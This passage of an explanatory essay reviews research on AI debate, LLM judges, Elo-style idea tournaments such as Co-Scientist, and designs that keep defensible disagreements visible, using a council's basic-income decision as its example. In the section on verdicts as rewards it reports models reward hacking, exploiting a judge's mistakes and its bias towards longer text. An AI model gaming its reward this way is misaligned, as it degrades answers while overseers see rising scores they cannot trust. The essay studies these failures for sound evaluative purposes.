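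The judge also favoured the second debater in nearly every pairing of models when that debater could read the first one's argument before replying. If a council used that format to debate basic income, the order of speakers could determine the outcome of a close case.

### A disputed question may still have an answer

The most encouraging results come from disputed claims that evidence can settle. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block airborne germs less well than surgical ones. They questioned either two GPT-4o debaters on opposite sides or a single GPT-4o adviser, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

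Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after the debates, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after they talked to the single adviser. The adviser did the most harm to people with mainstream views who had started with the right answer. Only 39.5% of them kept it when the adviser argued for the wrong one. The sceptics improved with both methods, and the difference between the methods was too small to rule out chance.

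In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI judges on little-known scientific and technical developments. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while the accuracy of those who questioned a single adviser fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Guessing may explain part of the gain after debate, because people who gave up a false belief and guessed would have reached 50%.

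AI judges had less consistent results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (a drop that could be due to chance), and three other commercial models hardly changed or improved slightly. The researchers then gave the AI judges a true or a false belief about the topic before the debate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it started with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it started with the false one, so the debates widened the gap between the two groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when it started with false beliefs, rising from 3.5% to 20.2%. These models may partly have been following an instruction to hold a belief, which is different from having a prejudice.

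All the questions in both studies had known answers. Rahman and colleagues took their claims from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. People can still disagree when the answer is known. Millions can dispute a claim about masks that a laboratory measurement settles, for example. A question is underdetermined if the evidence and what follows from it don't settle the answer, even when nobody disputes it. The question of basic income remains underdetermined when seven copies of a model all return "yes".

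In the study by Rahman and colleagues, between 24% and 28% of participants switched answers after a debate, depending on their prior views. Checked against the answer key, these switches improved accuracy overall. If a quarter of a council switched after a debate on basic income, some might have learned a fact about the trials and others might have been swayed by a vivid story about a family in poverty, and there would be no answer key to separate the two groups. The study's results support using debate for the factual parts of the question, especially where the alternative is a single persuasive adviser, but they don't show which priority should win.

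The AI judges with implanted beliefs suggest another risk. A judge told to prioritize reach and a judge told to prioritize the poorest might read the same debate and each become more confident in its initial answer. That could be reasonable, since each would have learned more about how the options perform by its own standard. But a council using only one of those judges might mistake its rising confidence for evidence that the question has a single right answer.

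### Ratings with more than one right answer

Developers usually test AI judges as if every item had one correct rating. Several people rate each item, and the developer combines their ratings into a single "gold label", often the majority's choice. The developer then chooses the AI judge that matches the most labels. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, examined what happens when careful raters could defend more than one rating. Raters may reasonably differ, for instance, on whether a long answer is helpful or whether a comment is toxic.

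The standard method is forced choice, in which a rater must pick one option. Guerdan and colleagues compare it with response sets, in which a rater selects every option they consider reasonable. Suppose 100 specialists judge whether the evidence favours a basic income or targeted benefits, and sixty of them think either answer is reasonable. When forced to choose, three quarters of those sixty pick targeted benefits, perhaps because they are closer to current policy.

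| What the specialist considers reasonable | Number of specialists | Forced to choose: basic income | Forced to choose: targeted benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only basic income | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Only targeted benefits | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Either | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 55 |

The gold label is "targeted benefits", by 55 to 45. An AI judge therefore gets full marks on this item for picking targeted benefits and none for picking basic income, even though more specialists consider basic income a reasonable answer (30 + 60 = 90) than targeted benefits (10 + 60 = 70).

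The forced choices can't reveal the mistake. The share choosing basic income is the share who accept only that answer, plus the share who accept both multiplied by how often they pick it:

0.30 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.45

The result would also be 0.45 if 45 specialists accepted only basic income and 55 accepted only targeted benefits. Those specialists would be deeply divided, while most of the specialists in the table agree that the question is open. Guerdan and colleagues prove a general version of this formula for any number of options, with an extra step for raters who tick or miss an option through inattention. To work backwards from forced choices, a developer needs to know how often raters who accept both options choose each one, which the forced choices don't record.

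When human raters or AI judges must choose one answer, their choice doesn't show whether they also found the other reasonable. Letting them give a response set, meaning every answer they accept, solves this problem, as does adding a "maybe" option with an instruction to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. When Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the model chosen by the usual method performed as much as 34% worse than the one chosen by methods that allow for several right ratings. The same problem arises when a judge must pick the better of two ideas for a ranking.

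Response sets don't show which positions are defensible. A rater may tick both boxes to avoid thinking about a hard case, and most rating tasks don't require raters to consider whether an answer would survive an informed objection. But specialists who had read the objections could use response sets to draw up the outside list of positions that the survival test needs. Reducing the responses to a majority label would remove most of those positions before the test began.

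### When verdicts become rewards

Developers can use a judge's verdicts to train the debaters as well as to decide individual debates. Training was the original purpose, and the judge's preferences can then affect every answer the debaters later give.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model this way on competition mathematics. The model wrote a solution as Alice and a short critique as Bob. A weaker Gemini model then judged the exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, for example, she got a reward of 0.75 and Bob got 0.25. In a comparison without Bob, the judge saw only Alice's solution.

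Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. In early trials, the critic also exploited the judge's bias towards longer text. It wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they acknowledge that this leaves less room for nuance.

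*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic makes a judge's verdicts accurate enough to serve as rewards. On programming and logic problems, a critic helped in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

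All of this evidence comes from problems with checkable answers. Kenton and colleagues list "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks that need methods like theirs, but they didn't test any. Elasky and colleagues say that their result may not carry over to fields where a program can't check the answer. Neither of their conditions can apply to the choice between reaching more people and helping the poorest, because that choice has no right answer for the critic to be better at recognizing and nothing for the judge to check.

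The rest is inference, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose that, after hearing the best critique of each answer, the judge gives five of its eight votes to a yes on basic income and three of eight to a no. If the model says yes with probability q, its average reward is:

0.625q + 0.375(1 − q) = 0.375 + 0.25q

The reward is highest when q is 1, so training pushes the model towards always saying yes. If one judge leaned five to three towards yes, every copy of the trained model would say yes, and a panel of seven copies would start at 7–0. Training methods that penalize a model for changing too much might stop it short of certainty. A judge that gave higher marks to answers setting out both positions could reverse the effect. Without such a change, averaging more votes doesn't help, because it only measures the judge's lean more precisely.

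Reward hacking would also be hard to notice on an open question, because a developer would see rewards rise but have no correct answers to measure accuracy against. Kenton and colleagues could detect it because they had the correct answers and saw accuracy fall as rewards rose.

### Limiting debate to questions the judge can check

A defender of judged debate could answer that the judge doesn't have to decide the whole question. Debaters could argue about whether residents would move away or how many people miss out on means-tested benefits, and the council could weigh the results itself. In the newest theory of debate, breaking a question into parts is one of the rules.

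*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Alice divides a claim into smaller claims and says which are true. Everyone has agreed in advance how the smaller claims combine. Bob can challenge one of them or object that Alice's conclusion depends too heavily on small details. Suppose the agreed rule is to accept a claim if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding one of these errors with a single random pick, and about a 95% chance with ten.

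Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. One bad paper would overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules let Bob win by pointing this out. Li and colleagues think this is fair, because an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgments shouldn't fail when one of those judgments changes.

Losing a debate on an underdetermined question doesn't show that a claim is false. Alice lost because the evidence was too close for the method to settle. Somebody who argued that most of the papers *don't* support the claim would have had 49 against 50 and lost for the same reason. A council could run the debate in both directions and treat a double loss on these grounds as a sign that the question is open. If it ran only one debate, it would get a plain "no" and could easily misread that as evidence against the claim.

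The need for an agreed rule is a bigger obstacle. A council might agree on how to count papers, but the basic income panel disagrees about how to combine the answers. Li and colleagues assume that each problem has a correct answer and that the rule for combining smaller claims leads to it, so their guarantees don't cover a dispute about the rule. The council could use debates to establish the scores of 8, 4, 3 and 8, then report that basic income comes out ahead if reach gets more than 44% of the weight. The people accountable for the decision would then choose what to prioritize.

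This works only as far as the smaller questions can be checked. A two-year trial can't settle whether people would work less under a permanent basic income, even though that looks like a question of fact. If two debaters have to argue yes or no on it, the judge is again choosing between defensible answers, and that choice will be harder to see once it is one of the four scores.

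## Tournaments that rank ideas

A judge who can compare two answers can also rank a hundred of them in a tournament. Unlike a judged debate, which discards the losing answer, a tournament keeps the runner-up on the list. How much disagreement the ranking preserves depends on how much a single number per idea can record and how far down the list people read.

### How wins become ratings

Co-Scientist uses a formula that the physicist Arpad Elo designed for rating chess players. Every newcomer starts with the same rating, and after each match some points pass from the loser to the winner. The more surprising the result, the more points change hands. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is:

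E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

When there are no draws, this is A's predicted chance of winning. It is 50% if the ratings are equal and about 64% if A leads by 100 points. After the match:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S − E)

Here S is 1 if A won and 0 if A lost, and K sets how far one match can move a rating.

Elo uses the same prediction rule as a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model, each idea has a strength s, and the chance that A beats B is s_A ÷ (s_A + s_B). Setting s to 10^(R ÷ 400), where R is the idea's Elo rating, gives Elo's expected score. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the full set of recorded results most probable, so the order of the matches doesn't matter. Elo ratings are a running estimate of the same strengths, and recent matches affect them most.

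Both methods assume that one number per idea is enough to predict how it does against every opponent. Under this assumption, if A beats B and B beats C two times in three, A must beat C four times in five. Chess players roughly fit this assumption, but policies that people value for different reasons may not.

### Equal ideas, close calls and circles

Suppose the council enters two equally good schemes, both rated 1,200, and the judge in effect picks one at random. With K at 32, the winner gains 32 × 0.5 = 16 points and the loser drops 16, which puts them at 1,216 and 1,184. The formula now gives the winner a 55% chance of winning a rematch, although the only evidence is one random choice.

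Further matches don't remove the gap, because each one moves the ratings about as much as the last. If the two schemes kept playing, they would be about 60 points apart on average, and each would sometimes lead. Ten equally good schemes would typically span about 160 points. Using a smaller K or fitting the Bradley–Terry model to a long record of matches reduces the spread, but a reader who sees only the order can't tell whether the top scheme is better than the others or ranked first by chance.

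In the next case, the difference is real but small. Suppose 55% of specialists prefer the citywide payment and 45% prefer targeted benefits. The matching rating gap is 400 × log₁₀(55 ÷ 45), or about 35 points, which fairly reflects how close the two options are. But if the council keeps only the top entry, it drops targeted benefits entirely, even though 45% of specialists prefer them. As with a majority vote, more comparisons only make this outcome more certain.

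Results can also form a cycle, in which the first idea beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. This can happen when three judges with different priorities rank three schemes, one of which is a trial in the city's poorest district.

| Judge's priority | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the most people | Citywide payment | Targeted benefits | District trial |
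| Helping the poorest | Targeted benefits | District trial | Citywide payment |
| Learning whether unconditional payments work | District trial | Citywide payment | Targeted benefits |

Each judge is consistent, yet the citywide payment beats targeted benefits by two judges to one, targeted benefits beat the trial two to one, and the trial beats the citywide payment two to one. Every scheme wins three comparisons and loses three, so the best-fitting ratings are all 1,200. The ratings would be the same if nobody could tell the schemes apart. The council could then pick any of them, but here it has to decide which priority matters most, and the list doesn't show that it faces this choice.

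The tie also depends on an even schedule. According to *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024), Elo ratings still settle around one set of values when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but those values depend on how often each pair meets. Suppose the tournament picks one of the three judges at random for each match. If 80% of the matches are between the citywide payment and targeted benefits, and the other two pairings get 10% each, the citywide payment settles at about 1,249, the trial at 1,200 and targeted benefits at 1,151. If the trial and the citywide payment met most often instead, the trial would rank first. Whoever sets the schedule can therefore decide the ranking without changing any judge's opinion.

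### Where Co-Scientist loses alternatives and where it keeps them

Co-Scientist schedules matches unevenly. Google first described the system in February 2025, and *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) gave a full account in *Nature*. New hypotheses start with a rating of 1,200. The ranking agent tends to match each one with similar hypotheses, and gives priority to new and top-ranked ones. It compares top-ranked hypotheses in debates with several turns, and lower-ranked ones in a single turn. A hypothesis that would win 60% of its matches in the long run still has a 16% chance of losing its first two, and after that the system is likely to compare it less often and less carefully.

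Matching similar hypotheses helps keep several kinds of idea near the top, but it makes ratings from different groups hard to compare. Elo points only move between opponents, so a group of hypotheses that are mostly matched with one another will keep an average rating near 1,200, however good or bad the group is. The best idea in a weak group can then outrank a middling idea in a strong one. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge Elo's "assumptions and limitations", citing work on circular results, but still consider it a good proxy for relative ranking.

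A hypothesis can also disappear before its first match. If the system had been given the ulcer question in 1955, the generation agent would have searched a literature that hardly mentioned bacteria, so it might have proposed few bacterial hypotheses or none. A second strategy is to stage a debate among simulated experts and keep the refined hypothesis it produces, which merges whatever the experts disagreed about. A third strategy is more protective, because the agent reads the existing hypotheses and looks for areas they leave unexplored.

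The reflection agent then reviews each hypothesis, starting with a quick check that discards ideas that seem flawed or already known. After the 1954 study, the bacterial theory might well have seemed flawed. A hypothesis that fails this check gets no rating, so a scientist wouldn't find it even at the bottom of the list. The quick check also doesn't use web search, although search improved the agent's reviews in tests. On published ideas known to be correct, search raised the average correctness score from 7.4 to 8.46 out of 10. It also correctly lowered the novelty score from 6.14 to 2.38, since none of the ideas were new.

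Later reviews are less strict. In one, the agent splits a hypothesis into its assumptions and separates fatal errors from those a revision could fix. In another, which would have given the bacterial theory its best chance, the agent checks whether the hypothesis explains existing observations better than the current theory does.

The evolution agent refines and combines the leading hypotheses, though one of its prompts asks for ideas unlike the existing ones. It adds each result as a new hypothesis and leaves the originals unchanged, so a bad revision can't replace a good idea. On the council's list, it might combine the citywide payment with a supplement for the poorest. Both original schemes would stay in the tournament, but after a few rounds of this, combinations could fill the top of the list and push the originals too far down to be noticed.

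The proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, so a scientist can find an unusual idea without reading every entry. It also removes duplicates, which is riskier because two hypotheses can share most of their wording and still propose different mechanisms.

Finally, the meta-review agent looks for patterns in the reviews and debates and adds advice to the other agents' prompts. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a drug for ALS, a disease that attacks the nerve cells controlling movement. The drug might not pass from the blood into the brain. If 90% of reviews mention this problem, the advice ensures that all later reviews do. This improves the reviews if the objection is sound, but if it is only the prevailing opinion, the advice raises agreement among reviewers from 90% to 100%. The meta-review agent also writes the final overview from the top-ranked hypotheses, and the generation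 agent reads it when looking for further ideas.

Scientists can add their own hypotheses and reviews along the way. This is probably the system's strongest protection, because it can bring in ideas the model would never have proposed.

### What a rising rating was compared with

Gottweis and colleagues ran the system on 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine. They divided each run into ten equal stretches and recorded the highest rating among the hypotheses from each stretch, along with the average of the ten highest. Both measures rose over time.

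These ratings compare hypotheses with others in the same tournament, and the system's own ranking agent decides the matches. The rise therefore means that later hypotheses tended to beat earlier ones in that agent's judgement. They may have been better science, but they may also have fit the ranking agent's preferences better, since the evolution agent builds on past winners and the meta-review agent passes on lessons from past matches. Gottweis and colleagues stress that the system doesn't directly optimize the rating, but this feedback could have a similar effect.

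Seven biomedical experts wrote 15 difficult research goals and gave their own best guesses. Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually scored higher than those guesses and the answers of five other models, but the scores came from Co-Scientist's own rating system. Four AI models acting as judges also preferred its answers.

On 11 of the 15 goals, the experts ranked the answers of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) without knowing which system had written which. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. A system ranked at random would average 2.5, and with only 11 goals a difference that small could easily be luck. Gottweis and colleagues also say the evaluation was too small for reliable conclusions.

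The laboratory results are more persuasive. Oncologists read 30 top-ranked suggestions for reusing existing drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and chose five to test. Three inhibited cancer cells. In a second round, the system had to suggest drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer, and one of the top three, KIRA6, strongly affected some of the cell lines. The top-ranked hypothesis about how antibiotic resistance spreads matched a discovery that a research group had made but not yet published.

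So good ideas reach the top of the list. It is harder to say whether other good ideas are ranked lower, because the single drugs chosen for testing all came from near the top. A laboratory could find out by also testing a random sample of low-ranked candidates.

The main text of the *Nature* paper reports no measure of variety among the hypotheses. The closest result is that the proximity agent's similarity scores correlated strongly with differences in quality scores. Gottweis and colleagues take this as evidence that the system explores a problem comprehensively, but fifty variations on a single idea could show the same correlation. A more direct test would be to count the distinct mechanisms among the hypotheses at the start of a run and again in the final overview. The paper does warn that AI systems of this kind could end up "homogenizing research directions".

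### Variety before the ranking starts

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that much of the variety is lost before any agent ranks ideas. Developers train models to give the kind of answer that human raters prefer, and raters tend to prefer what is familiar and fits their own beliefs. A model trained this way proposes mainstream hypotheses more often than unusual ones. For example, a model asked for new battery materials might keep proposing the two or three families that fill the published literature. Critics and rankings can't restore the missing ideas, because they only choose among those the model has produced.

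To look for signs of this, Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four companies for hypotheses that would extend each of about 100 papers on biology and materials science. On the materials papers, answers from the same model had an average similarity score of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for answers from different companies' models. They also estimated how many distinct ideas a set of answers contained, treating near-duplicates as partial repeats. Ten hypotheses from one model contained 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten models contained only 3.6. On the biology papers, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

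Some overlap was inevitable because all the hypotheses had to extend the same paper, and ten human specialists might have overlapped too. The experiment also didn't compare models before and after preference training, so it shows that current models converge but not why. Training on much the same literature could be enough to make them converge. Whatever the cause, a tournament whose entries all come from one model, or even from several, may start with fewer real alternatives than entries.

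The narrowing isn't inevitable. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), further training made a small model's research proposals more original and more varied. The proposals were spread more evenly over seven types of research, an increase equivalent to about 1.4 extra types. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) found that more agents, longer exchanges and more varied personas each increased the variety of ideas. However, that study measured the quality of the ideas only through tournaments judged by GPT-4, and it lists circularity among its limitations. People may still have an advantage in variety. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, people working without AI produced the most varied set, followed by people who identified a problem and left the solution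 to an AI agent.

### Does variety improve the results?

Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, studied this on tasks that a program can score. They collected 11,000 runs by agents using six models on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions in which good entries earn medals. For up to the first five ideas in each run, they recorded which type of machine-learning model the idea relied on. They measured variety as the entropy of those types, using the same formula as stance entropy.

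Agents with more varied ideas won more medals, with a correlation of 0.57. But the agents fell into two clusters, and those running on stronger models scored higher on both measures, so the models' general ability could explain the correlation.

A controlled experiment dealt with this problem by using the same model, DeepSeek R1, throughout. The researchers ran two kinds of agent on 22 of the tasks, first with prompts that encouraged variety and then with prompts that asked for similar ideas. The share of attempts that won a medal fell from 45.5% to 38.6% for one kind of agent and from 47.0% to 38.6% for the other.

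About half of that drop came from two tasks on converting written text into its spoken form. The agents told to produce similar ideas kept trying to use the same language model, T5, and kept running out of time. The other agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to try. Variety helped there because the agents couldn't carry out some of their ideas, so agents that program better might need it less. The prompts for similar ideas also left out an instruction to start with a simple solution and move on to more complex ones, which may explain part of the difference.

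The value of testing an idea depends on what else is being tested, so a tournament ranking that rates each idea separately can lead to a worse choice of what to test. Suppose a laboratory can test five drugs, and the five top-rated ones all rely on a single mechanism that has a 40% chance of being right. If they succeed or fail together, the chance of finding a drug that works is 40%. If the laboratory instead keeps one of them and replaces the other four with lower-rated drugs that rely on four unrelated mechanisms, each with a 20% chance, the chance that at least one drug works is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8⁴, or about 75%.

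### Choosing what to test and deciding what to believe

The case for ranking is still strong. Google DeepMind describes Co-Scientist as able to explore thousands of research directions. In the leukaemia study, the experts' final review took about three hours, which is too little time to read everything, let alone test it. Without a ranking, scientists would still have to choose, and they might choose whatever was fashionable or closest to their earlier work. A ranked list at least keeps the lower-ranked entries available, so a scientist with an unusual interest can start further down.

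A ranking also does less harm if people use it only to decide what to work on. The philosopher of science Larry Laudan argued in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that scientists can reasonably pursue a theory they don't yet accept. An unlikely idea that takes a week to test may deserve to be tested before a likelier one that takes a year. Two scientists who disagree about which theory is true can agree on which experiment to run first without either changing their mind. The doctors in Zollman's bandit model can't do this, because they always use the drug they think is better.

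Co-Scientist's ratings are better suited to choosing which hypotheses to pursue than which to believe. The debates over leading hypotheses focus on novelty, correctness and testability, and only correctness is a reason to believe a hypothesis. The other two are reasons to investigate it, and a very novel idea may even be less likely to be true. For example, binimetinib, one of the three successful drugs in the leukaemia experiments, had shown limited benefit in an earlier trial with patients who had already had many other treatments. Co-Scientist proposed using it as an early treatment instead, and it strongly inhibited most of the leukaemia cell lines in the laboratory. That makes the proposal worth pursuing, but it doesn't show that the drug would help patients. Gottweis and colleagues call these experiments a "viability check" that can't replace proper preclinical and clinical testing.

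A scientist who tests the top five entries in a ranking soon gets results that can correct it. The council could likewise use a tournament to choose a scheme to try in one district, and the trial would provide evidence about the scheme's effects on work and poverty. But a trial can't show which of the council's priorities should come first. If the council reads the top entry as the right policy, it will have adopted whichever priority the judge happened to apply.

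## Designs meant to keep defensible alternatives alive

A council is less likely to adopt a priority by accident if it can see where the agents disagreed and why. Researchers have proposed several ways to keep that information, some of which require very few resources.

### Blind first answers

The simplest design has every agent answer alone and saves those answers before any agent reads the others. Du and colleagues' peer debate already starts with separate answers, but it outputs only the final answer. Systems in which agents speak in turn lose more of the disagreement, because later agents see earlier answers before giving their own. GPT-4.1 agreed with Claude far more often when it could see Claude's verdict first.

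Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, tested panels of three agents that normally replied to one another in turn. Having each agent write its own draft first improved performance by up to 3.3%. Restricting communication while the agents improved their answers, a second method, improved it by up to 7.4%. The tests used two versions of Llama 3 and questions with known answers, so these gains show that independent drafts contain useful information, but not that defensible positions survive.

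Agents that work alone don't necessarily make different choices. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) had groups of sixteen copies of one model search a grid for hidden rewards. The copies had no instructions about where to begin, yet they chose the exact centre in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves. Adding one sentence that asked for a random starting point raised the average reward by 9.4 points on a scale of 100. Random choice works for a search, where any starting point is legitimate, but an agent that picked a random answer on basic income would only be inventing a disagreement.

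Blind answers help with the survival and openness tests because a reader can compare the opening split with the final vote. They also provide a baseline for the cause test, especially if the system prompts each agent to reconsider alone before it sees its peers' answers. This extra step requires one more reply per agent.

### Limiting who sees whom, and when

In Zollman's simulations, scientists did better on hard problems when fewer of them shared results. Three 2026 experiments put language models, or decision rules copied from them, into networks of different shapes.

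In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (June 2026), Mehdizadeh and Hilbert had sixteen copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash play a naming game. Each agent had three neighbours. In every round, a program picked two neighbouring agents, and each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Over 432 runs, more letters stayed in use in clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours tend to be linked to each other, than in networks where any agent could reach any other in a few steps.

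Which networks settled faster depended on how many past games the agents remembered. With a memory of ten games, clustered networks settled after about 190 rounds and the others after 615. With a memory of two, clustered networks took 926 rounds and the others 419. A group counted as settled once the number of letters in use stopped falling, and clustered groups often still had several in use at that point.

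*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, October 2026) describes simulations of up to 100,000 agents using decision rules extracted from four models. The agents chose between two words, such as "young" and "old". For three of the models, agents took longer to agree when the network had fewer links. With QwQ-32B, one of these three, a network with four links per agent took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long as one linking every agent to every other, depending on the words.

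The delay rarely kept the losing word in use. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, every run reached consensus on every network. The other two combinations, both with Llama, never reached consensus in a complete network. One of them reached consensus every time in a sparse network with evenly spread links, so limiting contact removed a disagreement that full contact had preserved.

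In July, He, Kuhlman and Deng ran the only one of the three experiments in which some answers were better than others. Agents had fifteen rounds to find high rewards on the grid, and each could see the choices and rewards of three neighbours. With random starting points, groups earned more in networks where information spread faster. The researchers' estimates imply a gap of about 2.3 points between the fastest and slowest networks, much less than the gain from the extra sentence about starting points. Slower networks had no advantage on the harder grids either. The agents copied their neighbours a lot. In 86% of their later moves, they chose a spot within three squares of one a neighbour had just tried, compared with 54% for people in an earlier experiment.

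These results support the formal models on speed, since sparse networks usually take longer to agree. They give mixed support to the idea that sparse networks preserve alternatives, and none to the idea that this leads to better answers. But the July experiment isn't a close test of Zollman's model. His doctors could be misled by an unlucky batch of patients, whereas these agents saw the exact reward at every spot. All eight networks also had the same number of links.

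The naming game is even further from the council's problem, because its agents are coordinating on a convention rather than investigating a question. No evidence favours the letter M over the letter Q, and the agents earn points for matching. Whether a group ends with three letters or one, it has neither preserved nor lost any defensible positions. The basic income panel's agreement would be equally uninformative if its members were rewarded for agreeing.

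Limited contact has drawbacks besides delay. In Wan and colleagues' discussions, sparse networks didn't protect facts. Uneven networks are also easier to manipulate. In the most uneven network that Passaro and colleagues tested, agents that never changed their word could typically overturn an established convention if they made up 3% of the population and held the best-connected positions, compared with 16% if they were placed at random. An agent that summarizes the debate for all the others holds a similarly well-connected position.

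A designer can instead leave all the agents connected and ask for dissent only when their answers become too similar. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (Arman, 2026) tested this on groups of five agents that had been discussing a false claim, such as that Napoleon was unusually short, before they received a correction. When the agents' messages became too alike, a program told each agent to find a different flaw in the consensus. This raised the share of groups that rejected the false claim by 17.7 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini, but the share stayed at about 26% or 27% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

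Gemini's messages became more varied, but 94% of a sample of its replies kept the false claim and gave a new explanation for it. Measuring only the variety of the text would have made the method look successful. The experiment also tests whether groups can abandon a mistake, and a prompt that helps them do so might just as easily unsettle a defensible position.

### Different models, evidence or standards

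Developers often try to create variety by giving copies of one model different personas. In Arman's experiment with GPT-4o-mini, fixed personas lowered the recovery rate by 8.1 points. Changing the model may work better. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) had three agents argue for different policies and seven evaluators rank the policies without seeing each other's rankings. Sela assigned each evaluator a value, such as security, efficiency or simplicity. In one version, all the agents ran on Mistral 7B. In the other, the evaluators ran on seven different small models.

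Based on Sela's concentration scores, the most popular option for child welfare policy got an average of about 5.6 of the seven votes with Mistral alone and about 4.5 with seven different models. On housing policy, the average fell from 4.5 to 3.4, and the option that won most often changed from public housing to rent control. Public housing won 23 of 25 runs with Mistral alone, but the mixed panels chose rent control in 15 of 35 runs and public housing in 12.

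Some of this may be due to Mistral's own leanings, because Sela didn't test panels made of copies of the other models. Some of the extra disagreement also came from poor reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 graded how well each evaluator's argument reflected its assigned value. Among pairs of values that ought to conflict, both evaluators reasoned faithfully in only 55% of cases on child welfare and 45% on housing.

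As a remedy, giving less weight to the badly reasoned votes had opposite effects on the two questions. It spread support more evenly on child welfare but concentrated it on housing, where the two most coherent evaluators both tended to favour deregulation. Sela recommends reporting the results with and without the weights. In an earlier version of the system, evaluators read summaries of each other's criticisms before reconsidering. They then switched to whichever option nobody had criticized, which made the false consensus worse.

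Giving agents different evidence is useful while they are searching for facts or hypotheses, but they should pool it before they answer. For the council's question, it is better to give them different standards. One agent can judge every scheme by how many people it reaches, and another by how much it gives the poorest. The report can then show which standard leads to which answer. It shouldn't present the vote count as a finding, because a 4–3 split would only reflect how many agents the designer assigned to each standard.

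### Making agents account for their changes

Another design requires an agent to explain what changed its mind. A record might show that an agent moved from no to yes because it had mistaken a five-year cost for an annual one, which a reader can check. A statement such as "I found the other agents' points convincing" would not be enough. Wan and colleagues suggest related safeguards, including a shared ledger of evidence, a list of caveats and a check before the panel declares a consensus, but leave them for future work.

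Stated reasons are more useful for the reasons test than for the cause test, because a model can choose its new answer before it writes the explanation. The rule also needs careful wording, since Wang and Yang's grounding rule made the agents' arguments much more similar.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues make this kind of record central to KITA AI, which they introduced in September 2026. The user, or a language model, chooses which affected groups and value systems the agents will represent. Each agent states its proposal and the support for it. An agent that objects must quote the argument it attacks, and an agent that does not answer an objection concedes the point. The system stores the exchange as a graph in which objections link arguments to the arguments they attack.

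KITA AI then decides which proposals survive, drawing on a 1995 theory by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. Suppose one agent objects that basic income would exceed the city's budget, and another shows that the objection relies on a misread table. The correction defeats the objection, so the proposal stands. The decision is harder when two arguments defeat each other, such as "reach matters more than helping the poorest" and its opposite. Dung's theory allows a cautious reading, in which neither argument is accepted, and a permissive one, in which each belongs to a separate set of arguments that can answer every attack on it. The permissive reading comes close to the idea of a defensible position. The KITA AI paper doesn't specify which reading the system uses.

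If the agents fail to converge, KITA AI reports their disagreement as the outcome, with the reasons for each position. Separate modules can assess the same proposals by different standards, such as an ethical tradition or the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. This design addresses most of the five tests, but the paper doesn't compare KITA AI with ordinary debate, so it's unknown whether the system preserves more defensible positions. Under the concession rule, a defensible position could also disappear just because an agent overlooked an objection and left it unanswered.

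### Several positions, or one statement everyone can sign

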